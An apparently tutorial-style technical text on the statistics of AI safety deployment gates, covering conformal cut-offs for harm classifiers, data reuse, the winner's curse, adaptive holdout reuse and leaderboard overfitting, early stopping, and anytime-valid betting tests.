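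The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, no certified cut-off breaks the limit. It may run dozens of tests, but it needs no correction for their number because it can't certify any bad cut-off without certifying the first bad one on the list, and that test errs with probability at most δ. If the developer applies the procedure to the plain miss rate instead, each test uses the same binomial sum as the order-statistic method.

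Messoudi and Mansar tested the procedure on six data sets with limits from 5% to 50% and δ at 10%. The observed risk on separate test data exceeded the limit in 7.8% of the settings where they could measure it, compared with roughly half for simpler rules. One of those rules allows any input whose reported harm probability is below the limit. That works only if the reported probabilities are accurate, and their accuracy varied widely. One model's probabilities were off by an average of about 3 percentage points on a set of moderation prompts and 29 on a set of scientific documents.

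The 7.8% figure is encouraging but isn't a direct test of the 10% guarantee, because the observed risks vary by chance on test sets of 250 to 1,050 items and many of the settings share the same data.

The share of harmful inputs among those allowed is a weak safety measure when harmful requests are rare. If they make up 1% of traffic, a system that blocks nothing meets a 5% limit. In the safety and moderation data sets that Messoudi and Mansar used, between 44% and 67% of test inputs were harmful, so a system that blocked nothing would have failed that limit. The developer in the running example should limit the miss rate, which doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are.

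### When the calibration data also shape the system

All four methods assume that the calibration requests did not influence the classifier, the candidate cut-offs or the limit. Suppose an engineer trains the classifier on the same harmful requests that later set the cut-off. A large network can memorise them and score every one near 1, which puts the cut-off near 1 too. New harmful requests, which the network has not memorised, then fall below it. The counting argument fails because the calibration requests, unlike the next request, shaped the score.

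A milder version of the problem arises when a developer computes cut-offs for 20 classifiers on the same 59 harmful requests and deploys whichever classifier blocks the fewest harmless ones. Each cut-off has at most a 5% chance of breaking the limit, but the selection favours classifiers that happened to score these harmful requests highly. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer can set each cut-off at an error level of 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which raises the minimum from 59 requests to 117. Alternatively, the developer can choose the classifier on development data and then compute one cut-off from 59 fresh harmful requests. Choosing among whole models on a holdout raises the same problem.

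The effect is larger when the system makes a new choice for every request. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example that is easy to adapt to classifiers. Suppose each of 20 classifiers misses a different 5% of harmful requests, so that every harmful request gets past exactly one of them. A system that always follows the most lenient verdict then misses every harmful request. Dividing α by the number of candidates fixes this, but it lowers the limit for each classifier to 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration requests under an average guarantee.

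Hegazy and colleagues show that adding some randomness to the choice reduces the correction needed. If no candidate is more than twice as likely to be selected as it would be in an even draw, halving α is enough. Their best rule of this kind still never selects from the least attractive half of the candidates.

The limit can also depend on the data. A developer might compute cut-offs for limits from 1% to 10%, look at how many harmless requests each would block, and settle on 4%. The developer has then used the calibration set to choose the limit as well as the cut-off, and the guarantee for a limit fixed in advance no longer applies. Zhou and Zhu let people choose a level from such a trade-off curve and then recalibrate at that level on a separate part of the data.

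In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) keep these steps separate for a system that decides whether an enhanced industrial inspection image can go straight to the defect detector's users or needs human review. They tuned the system's cut-off on about 30% of the calibration images, then tested it on the other 70% with exact binomial bounds. They repeated this process with five separately trained versions, and only one passed. They did not offer that version for deployment because the guarantee covers only a system chosen before its results are known.

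### Chains of cut-offs

Reuse is harder to spot when one cut-off determines which data are used to set the next. The developer might run requests through two classifiers in turn and calibrate the second on the harmful requests that got past the first. If both steps use the same calibration set, those requests also helped to set the first classifier's cut-off, which selected them.

Yang and colleagues studied chains like this using a small example whose error can be calculated exactly. They draw 40 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first step sets an upper limit meant to keep the lower half, and the second sets a lower limit meant to keep half of what remains. The resulting range should contain at least 25% of new numbers, so a higher figure is safer.

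| Method | Share of new numbers in the range |
|---|---|
| Target | at least 0.25 |
| Same 40 numbers for both steps | 0.2437 |
| Fresh numbers for the second step | 0.2732 |
| Widest limits from five random splits | 0.4369 |

Reuse fell just short of the target. The rule puts the upper limit at the 21st-lowest number and keeps 21 survivors, including the number that set the limit. The lower limit then falls at the 11th-lowest, which leaves 10 of the 41 gaps between and around the numbers, or 24.4%. A new number had no part in setting the first limit, so it is no longer exchangeable with the survivors. Dropping the number that set the limit fixes the problem here and gives 11 of the 41 gaps, or 26.8%. The figure of 0.4369 comes from a deliberately cautious method that splits the data five times and uses the more generous limit at each step, which is safe but keeps far more than it needs to.

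In a separate simulation of a supply chain, reusing calibration data did no visible harm. Coverage was 0.8201 when three steps shared the same 1,200 calibration cases and 0.8198 with fresh data, against a target of 0.8182. Two features of the set-up probably explain this. The error from counting the borderline case shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it is tiny with 1,200 cases. The simulation also refitted its predictors on separate training data, so the calibration cases could influence later steps only through the cut-offs.

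A developer can't rely on either feature in general. If the later score is fitted to the reused cases, each one can put the ranking off by a full place. At worst, when every case in a later step is reused, no finite cut-off carries a guarantee.

Using fresh data at every step restores the guarantee but uses up the data quickly. In an experiment that divided 300 cases among ten steps, about two-thirds of the runs had at least one step with too few cases to set a cut-off. If the scores stay fixed throughout, dropping the borderline cases lets the developer reuse the data safely and uses up much less of it.

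### Redrawing the calibration set

A developer can also follow the rules for each calibration set and still cheat by drawing several and choosing among the results. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) simulated this with an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels and should include the right one 90% of the time. With a single calibration set, this rate, called coverage, averaged 90.03%. Drawing 20 calibration sets and deploying the result with the lowest coverage reduced the average to 89.20%.

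The researchers used the full pool of data to pick the worst result. A real developer would not have that data, but one with a single classifier could still pick the least safe of the 20 cut-offs by choosing the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. That is the highest cut-off, which also lets through the largest number of harmful requests.

The drop of 0.8 percentage points is small, but the size of the effect depends on the size of the calibration set. With 500 harmful requests and a conformal limit of 5%, the highest of 20 cut-offs would miss about 7% on average. The order-statistic method is also affected: with 59 requests per set, one cut-off has a 4.8% chance of exceeding the limit, and the highest of 20 has a 63% chance. An auditor who recomputed the deployed cut-off from its calibration set would find no error. To detect the problem, the auditor would need to know about the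 other 19 sets.

Papamichalis and colleagues propose rounding the cut-off in the cautious direction to a grid whose position is fixed at random before anyone draws data. Most calibration sets then give the same cut-off, so there is little to gain by choosing between them. When the grid was set so that two calibrations would disagree at most 1% of the time, selecting from 20 calibration sets left coverage unchanged to three decimal places, but the average set of labels grew from 15 to 56. A grid that allowed disagreement 10% of the time raised the average to only 18 labels, and even the least favourable of 20 calibrations then covered 91.7%.

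A developer with 20 calibration sets can instead pool them and compute one cut-off. If each set has 59 harmful requests, the pool has 1,180, and the order-statistic method can then set a cut-off much closer to the 5% limit without breaking its guarantee.

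## Tuning and choosing models on the test data

Developers usually have more than one model to test. In the running example, the developer might have 20 candidates with different training settings or system prompts, run them all on the same 300 requests, and release one that finishes without a failure. Suppose each candidate has a true failure rate of exactly 1%, so none of them should pass. Each candidate has a 4.9% chance of finishing without a failure. If the candidates fail independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰, or 63%.

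The 95% guarantee still holds for any candidate the developer names before the test, but not for whichever candidate does best on it, because the developer uses the test results to identify that candidate.

### The winner's curse

Choosing the candidate with the best score also makes that score misleadingly good. Each candidate in the example fails three times on average, but the lowest count among 20 independent candidates averages about 0.4, so the winner appears to fail on about 0.13% of requests, roughly an eighth of its true rate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most.

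The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates' true failure rates differ. If they differ by much more than the chance variation in the test, the model with the best score is usually one of the better ones. In the example, the candidates are equally bad, so the winner's lead is entirely due to luck.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that repeatedly generate several rewrites and keep the one with the best score. The systems reused one selection set in every round, and the researchers kept another 600 items per task to measure the real gains. Across nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the fraction of the measured gain that was real was about what a simple model of sampling noise predicted. A developer can use such a noise model to adjust the winner's score, but the adjustment doesn't show which AI model is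 best. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), adjusting scores reduced the inflation, but models with nearly equal ability remained hard to rank.

Public rankings have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site let some developers test several private variants and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within each score's margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit from it.

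### Candidates that fail on the same requests

The 63% figure is too high for most sets of candidates, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same requests. If all 20 failed on exactly the same requests, testing them would be the same as testing one, and the chance of a false pass would be 4.9%.

Suppose instead that half of each candidate's failures come from requests that all 20 fail, and the other half are unique to that candidate. A candidate can pass only if the test contains none of the shared requests, which happens 22% of the time with a test of 300. The chance that some candidate passes is therefore about 22%. If nine-tenths of the failures are shared, the chance is 6.6%.

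Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, studied 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. Accounting for this similarity let the researchers guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set.

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more often. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

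The developer can't use these figures to work out how much to lower the 63%. Two models that each fail on 1% of requests agree on at least 98% of them even if they never fail on the same request, so overall agreement is uninformative when failures are rare. The developer needs to know how often the models fail on the same requests, and can't estimate that well from a test with few failures.

### Splitting the error budget

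The correction for choosing among 20 cut-offs, which divides the 5% error limit equally between them, also works for 20 models, and the developer doesn't need to know the overlap. It relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. With a limit of 0.25% each, every candidate needs 597 clean items, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025.

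| Candidates fixed in advance | Error allowed for each | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 986 |

All the candidates can use the same items. Testing ten times as many candidates requires only about 229 more items, because the chance of a clean result shrinks exponentially as the test grows. When candidates fail independently, the correction requires few unnecessary items. For 20 candidates, it gives 597 items, while an exact calculation gives 594. The correction is more wasteful when candidates share most of their failures.

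The longer test also rejects more good models. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 55% chance of getting through 597 requests without a failure, compared with 74% for 299.

The developer can split the budget unequally, for example by allowing its preferred candidate a 4% chance of a false pass and dividing the remaining 1% among the other 19. The preferred candidate would then need 321 clean items, and each of the others would need 752. The developer has to choose any split before seeing results.

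The correction has to count every candidate tested, including those the developer discarded, so someone who sees only the published winner can't apply it. As with cut-offs, the developer can avoid the correction by choosing the winner on development data. The final test then requires 299 clean items again.

### Candidates built after earlier results

The union bound works for a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test data, but tuning usually makes the list depend on it. Suppose the first candidate fails on three of the 300 requests, and an engineer patches only those three before repeating the test. The second candidate has no failures on the test, although its true failure rate is still almost exactly 1%.

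Only two candidates took the test, but raising the requirement to 368 clean items, the number required for two fixed candidates, would not help, because the engineer could patch the failures in a test of any size.

Tuning and choosing models on the test data is adaptive reuse, because earlier results on that data influence what the developer tests next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy when the full list of tests is known and independent of the holdout, but that this approach does not carry over to adaptive choices, such as tuning training settings or deciding when to stop training.

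With a different sample, the engineer would have seen different failures and built a different second candidate. A valid correction has to cover every candidate the engineer might have built, not just the two that exist. Dwork and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If everything the developer has learned from the holdout fits in b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible next steps, so the error limit for the next step has to be multiplied by 2ᵇ.

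The number of items needed depends on what the developer learns from each test. Suppose the developer tests 20 candidates in turn and learns only the number of failures each time. A test of n items has n + 1 possible counts, so after 19 tests there could be as many as (n + 1)¹⁹ different versions of the last candidate. A union bound over all the possible candidates requires about 19,000 clean items, compared with 597 for a fixed list. That number is enough whatever the developer does between tests, though ordinary development may need far fewer.

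If the developer learns which items failed, this argument gives no guarantee for a test set of any size, because each extra item doubles the number of possible reports but reduces a bad model's chance of a clean result by only 1%.

### The boosting attack

An obvious defence is to hide the items and report only the score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that a developer can overfit to a test even so. Their setting is a machine-learning competition in which participants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of the labels, and the organiser keeps the rest for the final ranking. A participant who knows nothing about the problem can climb the leaderboard in four steps:

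1. Create k lists of random answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
4. Combine the kept lists by majority vote, label by label, and submit the result.

With 4,000 leaderboard labels, a random list typically scores within about a percentage point of 50%. The lists kept in step 3 average about 50.6%, so each is slightly better than chance on the leaderboard labels. The vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, it uses about 500 lists and gets roughly 61% of the leaderboard labels right. The lists are still random on labels outside the leaderboard, so the vote gets about 50% of those right.

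In general, the attack inflates the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of leaderboard labels. Blum and Hardt ran it with 4,000 leaderboard labels and held back another 8,000 to check the result. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, while the score on the held-back labels stayed close to chance.

Only the last submission depends on earlier results. The 1,000 random lists are fixed in advance, so the union bound covers them, and with 95% probability all of their scores are within 3.6 points of the true 50%. The final score is off by about 11 points, even though it is just one more submission.

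Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this, because every score depends on the labels and so reveals a little about them. Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. The attack still works when scores are off by up to about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points. The competition site Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is much finer.

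A team can follow much the same steps without meaning to cheat. It might try hundreds of small changes to a system prompt, keep each one that scores slightly better than average, and merge them into the release candidate. Mania and colleagues compare the attack to the common practice of combining selected models into one system.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) adapted the attack to language models. They built thousands of routers, each using a random rule to send every prompt to one of two models. They combined the rules of the routers that looked best into a final router by majority vote. The attacker never saw results on individual test items and received one of two restricted forms of feedback. In one, the leaderboard showed a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, it showed a router's score on each task, unless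 an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final router ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data.

| Benchmark | Only new overall records revealed | Task scores revealed |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
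| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out data in any trial. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. That is far more than most teams would make by hand, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The comparison between the columns still matters for safety tests, which often report failures by category. A breakdown by type of malicious software would help engineers find weaknesses, but it would also give them more results to tune against.

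### How much data adaptive reuse can require

Theorists study this problem by treating each test as a query, a request for an average over the population, such as a model's true failure rate. The answer has to be within a margin α of the truth. For k queries fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound together require

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2α²)

items for all k answers to be within the margin with probability 1 − δ. With a margin of five percentage points and δ at 5%, 100 queries need 1,659 items and 10,000 queries need 2,580.

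Adaptive queries can require many more items. The table shows how the number of items grows with k at a fixed margin, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Queries and answers | Items needed grows with |
|---|---|
| Fixed queries, exact sample averages | log k |
| Adaptive queries, best efficient method for the worst case | √k |
| Adaptive queries, exact sample averages in the worst case | k |

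The last row follows from the boosting attack. If the error is proportional to √(k/n), n must grow in proportion to k to keep the error constant. Dwork and colleagues reduce the required growth in n to about √k by adding random noise to each answer, so a hundred times as many queries require about ten times as much data.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved the first limit on such methods, showing that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer much more than n³ adaptive queries from n items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², so n has to grow at least as fast as √k to answer k queries accurately. Both results rely on a standard assumption from cryptography and on data with enough variety that the sample can't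 cover most of the possible cases. When the data have very many dimensions, the limits apply even to methods with unlimited computing power.

The proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not which items are in the sample. The analyst's queries use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers designed to trace pirated films back to the customers who leaked them. The answers gradually reveal the items in the sample. Once the analyst has identified nearly all of them, they can easily write a query whose answer on the sample is wrong for the population. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs roughly n² queries to identify each item, and therefore about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's analyst uses earlier answers more efficiently to choose later queries, and needs only about n² for the whole sample.

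The amount of data needed also depends on the required margin, α. When the number of possible data points is limited, methods with unlimited computing power can avoid the √k growth, but the data they need grows with 1/α³ instead of the 1/α² for fixed queries. Halving the margin therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four times. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) proves that the 1/α³ growth is nearly unavoidable for methods whose answers are accurate for both the sample and the population.

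No real developer behaves like the analyst in these proofs. The results limit what a method can guarantee without assumptions about the developer, but they don't predict how much a particular team will overfit. Studies of old benchmarks have often found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. The formulas also omit constants, so they don't give a specific number to replace the 597 in the running example when candidates are adaptive. A developer who wants the gate's 5% limit to hold after tuning on the holdout needs either fresh items or a method designed for reusing the holdout.

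### Which way the error goes

A developer who tunes refusals on the test requests is selecting for a low measured failure rate. Chance errors that make a candidate look safer also make it more likely to be chosen, so the chosen candidate's measured rate tends to be too low. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for any fixed set of candidates, the lowest observed failure rate is on average no higher than the lowest true one. When a deployment gate requires a low failure rate, this bias makes a false pass more likely.

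Tests for dangerous capabilities usually have the opposite bias. Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model can write a working exploit for a software flaw. They try 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks and report the highest success rate. If the true rate is 10% with every prompt and the results vary independently, the highest measured rate will average about 16%. A gate that holds back any model with a measured rate above 15% would stop this model 56% of the time. Reporting only the highest rate makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the likely error is to hold back a model that should have passed.

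The highest measured rate is biased upward only as an estimate of the chosen prompt's true success rate. It isn't a safe upper limit on the danger, because attackers may find a better prompt than any of the 20, and the test provides no evidence about prompts that nobody tried.

The bias can also favour release when the evaluators use the result as a baseline. Suppose they choose the prompt that scored 16%, add a safeguard, and measure the success rate again on fresh tasks. If the safeguard does nothing, the expected rate is still 10%, but the safeguard will appear to have prevented more than a third of the successes. To avoid this, the evaluators can choose the prompt on development tasks and then test the model with and without the safeguard on the same fresh tasks.

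## Stopping training or testing early

Engineers use the term "early stopping" for two practices. During training, they save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on some set of data. During testing, they watch the results arrive for a model that doesn't change and stop once it has passed, so the results determine how much data they collect.

### Choosing a checkpoint

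In the running example, training might produce 50 checkpoints, and the developer might keep the one with the lowest failure rate on the development set. The winner's curse then biases that rate downward, but it doesn't affect a separate holdout, where 299 clean requests are still enough.

If the developer uses holdout scores to choose the checkpoint, the number of clean requests required depends on what else the scores influence. If they only determine where to stop, the 50 checkpoints the training run could produce are the same whatever the scores are, and a union bound over them requires 688 clean requests. If the developer also changes the learning rate or adds training examples in response to the scores, later checkpoints depend on the holdout, and a correction for 50 candidates is no longer enough.

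### Sharing data between early stopping and calibration

A developer needs data both to choose a checkpoint of the classifier that screens requests and to calibrate its cut-off. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*, describe the standard solution as a three-way split, with separate data for training, choosing the checkpoint and calibration. A developer with only a few hundred harmful requests will want to use the same ones for the last two steps. The calibration requests are then no longer exchangeable with the next request, because they helped to choose the checkpoint and it did not.

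A bound by Yang and Kuchibhotla limits the damage. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, give it for independent data. If a developer chooses among M models on the same n cases that set the cut-off, the average miss rate can exceed its limit by at most about

(√(½ ln(2M)) + ⅓) / √n

With 100 checkpoints and 500 harmful requests, a 5% limit becomes a guarantee of about 14%. With 5,000 requests it becomes about 8%.

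Liang, Zhou and Sesia avoid this loss by letting the new case take part in the choice of checkpoint. Applied to the running example, their method works like this:

1. Train the classifier and save the checkpoints.
2. When a new request arrives, add it to the held-out requests as if it were harmful.
3. Select the checkpoint that does best on the enlarged set.
4. Score the harmful requests and the new one with that checkpoint.
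5. Allow the new request only if its score ranks in the lowest 5%.

If the new request is harmful, it influenced the choice of checkpoint in the same way as the other harmful requests, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The system may use different checkpoints for different requests, but it doesn't have to retrain anything. Storing 100 checkpoints of a common image network takes about 10 gigabytes.

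They tested the method on small image data sets, treating cats as the normal class and everything else as outliers. It detected more outliers than the three-way split because it left more images for training, and it still kept false alarms below the 10% limit. Reusing the data without correction worked about as well in their experiments. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so luck probably affects the choice among them less than the bound assumes. The researchers still recommend the valid method where storage allows, since uncorrected reuse can fail.

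*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) describes a method that lets every calibration case become training data. The current model scores each new labelled case before the developer trains on it. To judge a future request, the method compares it with each past case, using the model as it stood just before that case entered training. The guarantee weakens by a factor of two, so a system that aims to miss 5% of harmful requests will miss at most 10% on average, however erratically the model changed during training. If training is stable, the limit moves closer to 5%.

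### Testing until the model passes

Suppose now that the developer has frozen the model and tests it on an unused holdout. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold, still fails the 299-request test 45% of the time. After a single failure, the developer might reasonably extend the test to 473 requests, the size at which one failure is acceptable.

Each of these tests has a false-pass rate of at most 5%, but the combined rate is higher. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing after 299 requests. It has a further 2.60% chance of failing once in those 299 requests and not at all in the next 174. This brings the total to 7.6%, and further extensions would increase it.

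| Requests tested | Failures allowed | Chance that a model at 1% has passed by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

A developer who recalculates the exact bound after every request runs the same risk, because the bound for each number of failures first falls below 1% at these sizes.

If testing can be extended without limit, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time will eventually pass. *ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the peeking problem, in which the chance of a false rejection approaches 1 if someone keeps applying a test designed for a fixed sample size. Here the rejected hypothesis is that the model fails at least 1% of the time, so a false rejection is a false pass. Extensions add false passes mainly when the true failure rate is near the threshold. At a true rate of 2%, the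 extension to 473 requests raises the chance of passing only from 0.24% to 0.28%.

Repeating a failed test has a similar effect. If a developer discards each failed test and draws 299 new requests, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 9.7% chance of passing within two attempts and a more than 50% chance within 14. Because every attempt uses fresh data, the last test looks sound on its own, as a redrawn calibration set does.

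Stopping a test because it is going badly carries no such risk. A developer running the 299-request test can stop at the first failure, since no later result could produce a pass. Clinical researchers call this stopping for futility. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) notes that it doesn't increase false positives, though it can end a trial that would have succeeded.

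### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they have an ethical reason to stop a trial when a treatment clearly works. Testing at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced points gives an overall false-positive rate of about 14%. In group-sequential tests, researchers fix the number of analyses beforehand and divide the allowed 5% false-positive rate among them.

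Ciolino and colleagues compare the best-known ways to divide the allowed false-positive rate among five looks at the data. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires a very small p-value at first and one below about 0.04 at the last look, which is close to the limit for an ordinary test. They illustrate the need for early caution with a simulated trial of an ineffective treatment. A difference of 16 successes was statistically significant when each group had 143 patients, but the same difference was not significant at the end of the trial.

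In a Brazilian trial of a stroke treatment, researchers planned to recruit 690 patients and to analyze the results after a quarter, half and three-quarters of them had completed follow-up. They would stop at the first analysis if the p-value was below 0.0125. It was 0.004 after 174 patients, so they stopped recruiting.

The same approach fixes the developer's two-stage test. The developer can plan to release the model if the first 368 requests produce no failures. If exactly one fails, the developer continues to 497 requests and releases the model if there are no more failures. The chance of a false pass is 2.48% at the first stage and 2.52% at the second, or just under 5% in total. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, about as often as in a single test of 473 requests with one failure allowed. But the two-stage test needs only about 400 requests on average for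 such a model, because the model usually passes at the first stage.

An error-spending function lets the developer choose the timing later. It states how much of the budget α the test may have used once a fraction t of the planned data is in. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the function that Lan and DeMets proposed as an approximation to Pocock's method:

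α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

With a 5% budget, this version spends 3.1% by the halfway point, while the version that approximates O'Brien–Fleming spends only 0.6%. The timing of the looks still can't depend on the results, so a developer can't add a look because the model is doing well.

Regulators expect companies to write down these rules before a trial begins. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, warns that changing the sample size in response to an interim estimate can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change.

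### A test the developer can stop at any time

A developer who doesn't want to plan when to check the results can use a betting test. The developer starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model fails on at least 1% of requests. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, so a large gain is evidence against it.

To set the bets, the developer picks a failure rate that a good model might have, such as 0.2%. Each result multiplies the capital by the probability of that result at 0.2%, divided by its probability at 1%:

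- after a success, by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.0081
- after a failure, by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2

The developer releases the model if the capital ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error limit. With no failures, this takes 373 requests, the smallest n for which 1.0081ⁿ is at least 20. A failure cuts the capital to a fifth of its value, and recovering the loss takes about 200 more successes. A model with one failure passes after 574 requests in total, and one with two failures after 775.

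The choice of 0.2% affects how quickly good models pass, but not the guarantee.

| Failure rate bet on | Clean requests needed | Extra successes needed per failure | Average test length if the model has this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | No recovery possible | 299 |
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 | 445 |
| 0.2% | 373 | 200 | 623 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | 1,940 |

The first row is the zero-failure rule, because a developer who bets that the model never fails loses the whole stake at the first failure. Betting on a 0.2% failure rate adds 74 requests to the shortest possible test but lets the developer continue after a failure.

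A bet that is too optimistic can make the test very long. If the developer bets on a failure rate of 0.2% and the true rate is about 0.5%, the gains from successes barely cover the losses from failures. With the bet set at 0.5%, the same model passes after about 1,940 requests on average. A fixed test of 1,941 requests passes it only 82% of the time.

The developer can also change the bet using all earlier results, as long as they set it before seeing the next result. Each request multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(0.01 − Z), where λ is the size of the bet and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Betting on 0.2% corresponds to a λ of about 0.81. Z can also be a graded score between 0 and 1.

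### Why any stopping time is valid

At a true failure rate of exactly 1%, the average factor by which one request multiplies the capital is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1

At any higher rate, failures are more common and the average factor is below 1. So if the model should not pass, the expected capital after the next request is never more than the current capital, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale. Ville's inequality applies to any supermartingale M that starts at 1 and never goes below zero:

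P(M reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

Suppose a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and quits once it reaches 20. No rule for quitting can make fair or unfavourable bets profitable, so the expected final capital is at most 1. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would bring the average above 1.

The inequality limits the error over the whole run, so the developer can stop for any reason, whether the model has passed, the budget has run out, or a colleague who has seen the results wants to stop. The fixed-size test controls the error at only one sample size, so a developer who chooses among several sizes can pick the one where chance most favored the model. The betting test's 5% error rate already includes the chance of a lucky stretch at any sample size.

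The argument holds only if, when the hypothesis is true, every new request has at least a 1% chance of failure given the earlier results. If the developer puts the easiest requests first, capital can build up before a bad model receives a hard one. Paraphrases of earlier requests also violate the condition. The developer should shuffle the requests and place one bet per group of related items. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) likewise defines its guarantees over time by the number of clusters rather than individual results.

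### E-values and confidence sequences

The capital in the betting test is an example of an e-value, a non-negative number computed from data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) traces the modern theory to Vovk and Wang and to Grünwald and colleagues. Unlike a p-value, an e-value is stronger evidence against the hypothesis when it is larger. E-values from successive batches of fresh data can be multiplied, so if one team stops after 200 clean requests with a capital of 5, a second team can continue from 5 and needs another 173 clean requests to reach 20. The teams don't have to plan this in advance.

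A confidence sequence uses the same idea to bound the failure rate. The developer runs a separate betting test against each possible rate, and the bound at any moment is the highest rate that the tests haven't ruled out. With probability 95%, the bound stays at or above the true rate throughout the run. With an ordinary confidence bound, the 95% probability applies only at one sample size, chosen in advance.

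This flexibility makes the bound somewhat looser. After 373 requests without a failure, the betting test rules out a failure rate of 1%. A developer who had committed to 373 requests beforehand could have ruled out a rate of 0.80%.

The observed failure rate is still misleading after an early stop, even when the bound is valid. A model with a true rate of 0.2% has a 47% chance of passing the betting test with no failures, for an observed rate of zero. The FDA's draft explains that, in general, trials that can stop early for success tend to stop when the data are extreme. A developer who has used a test that can stop early should therefore report the bound alongside the observed rate.

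### Stopping language-model evaluations early

Evaluators want to stop early mainly because running and grading a model on a large benchmark is expensive. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the answers of earlier models to decide which questions to ask a new one, and reports the result as a confidence sequence. *CELEUS* (2026) starts from a large pool of test items and tries to grade as few as possible. A small, cheap model first predicts the result on every item. The method then repeats four steps:

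1. Pick an ungraded item at random, favouring items where the prediction looks unreliable.
2. Grade the larger model's answer to that item.
3. Estimate the pool's average from the grades so far and the predictions for the rest, then correct for the error in the newest prediction.
4. Bet against each possible value of the average, and stop if the values still standing form a narrow enough interval.

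The correction in step 3 divides the prediction error by the item's chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 items. This keeps the estimate unbiased at each step even though the method is more likely to select some items than others.

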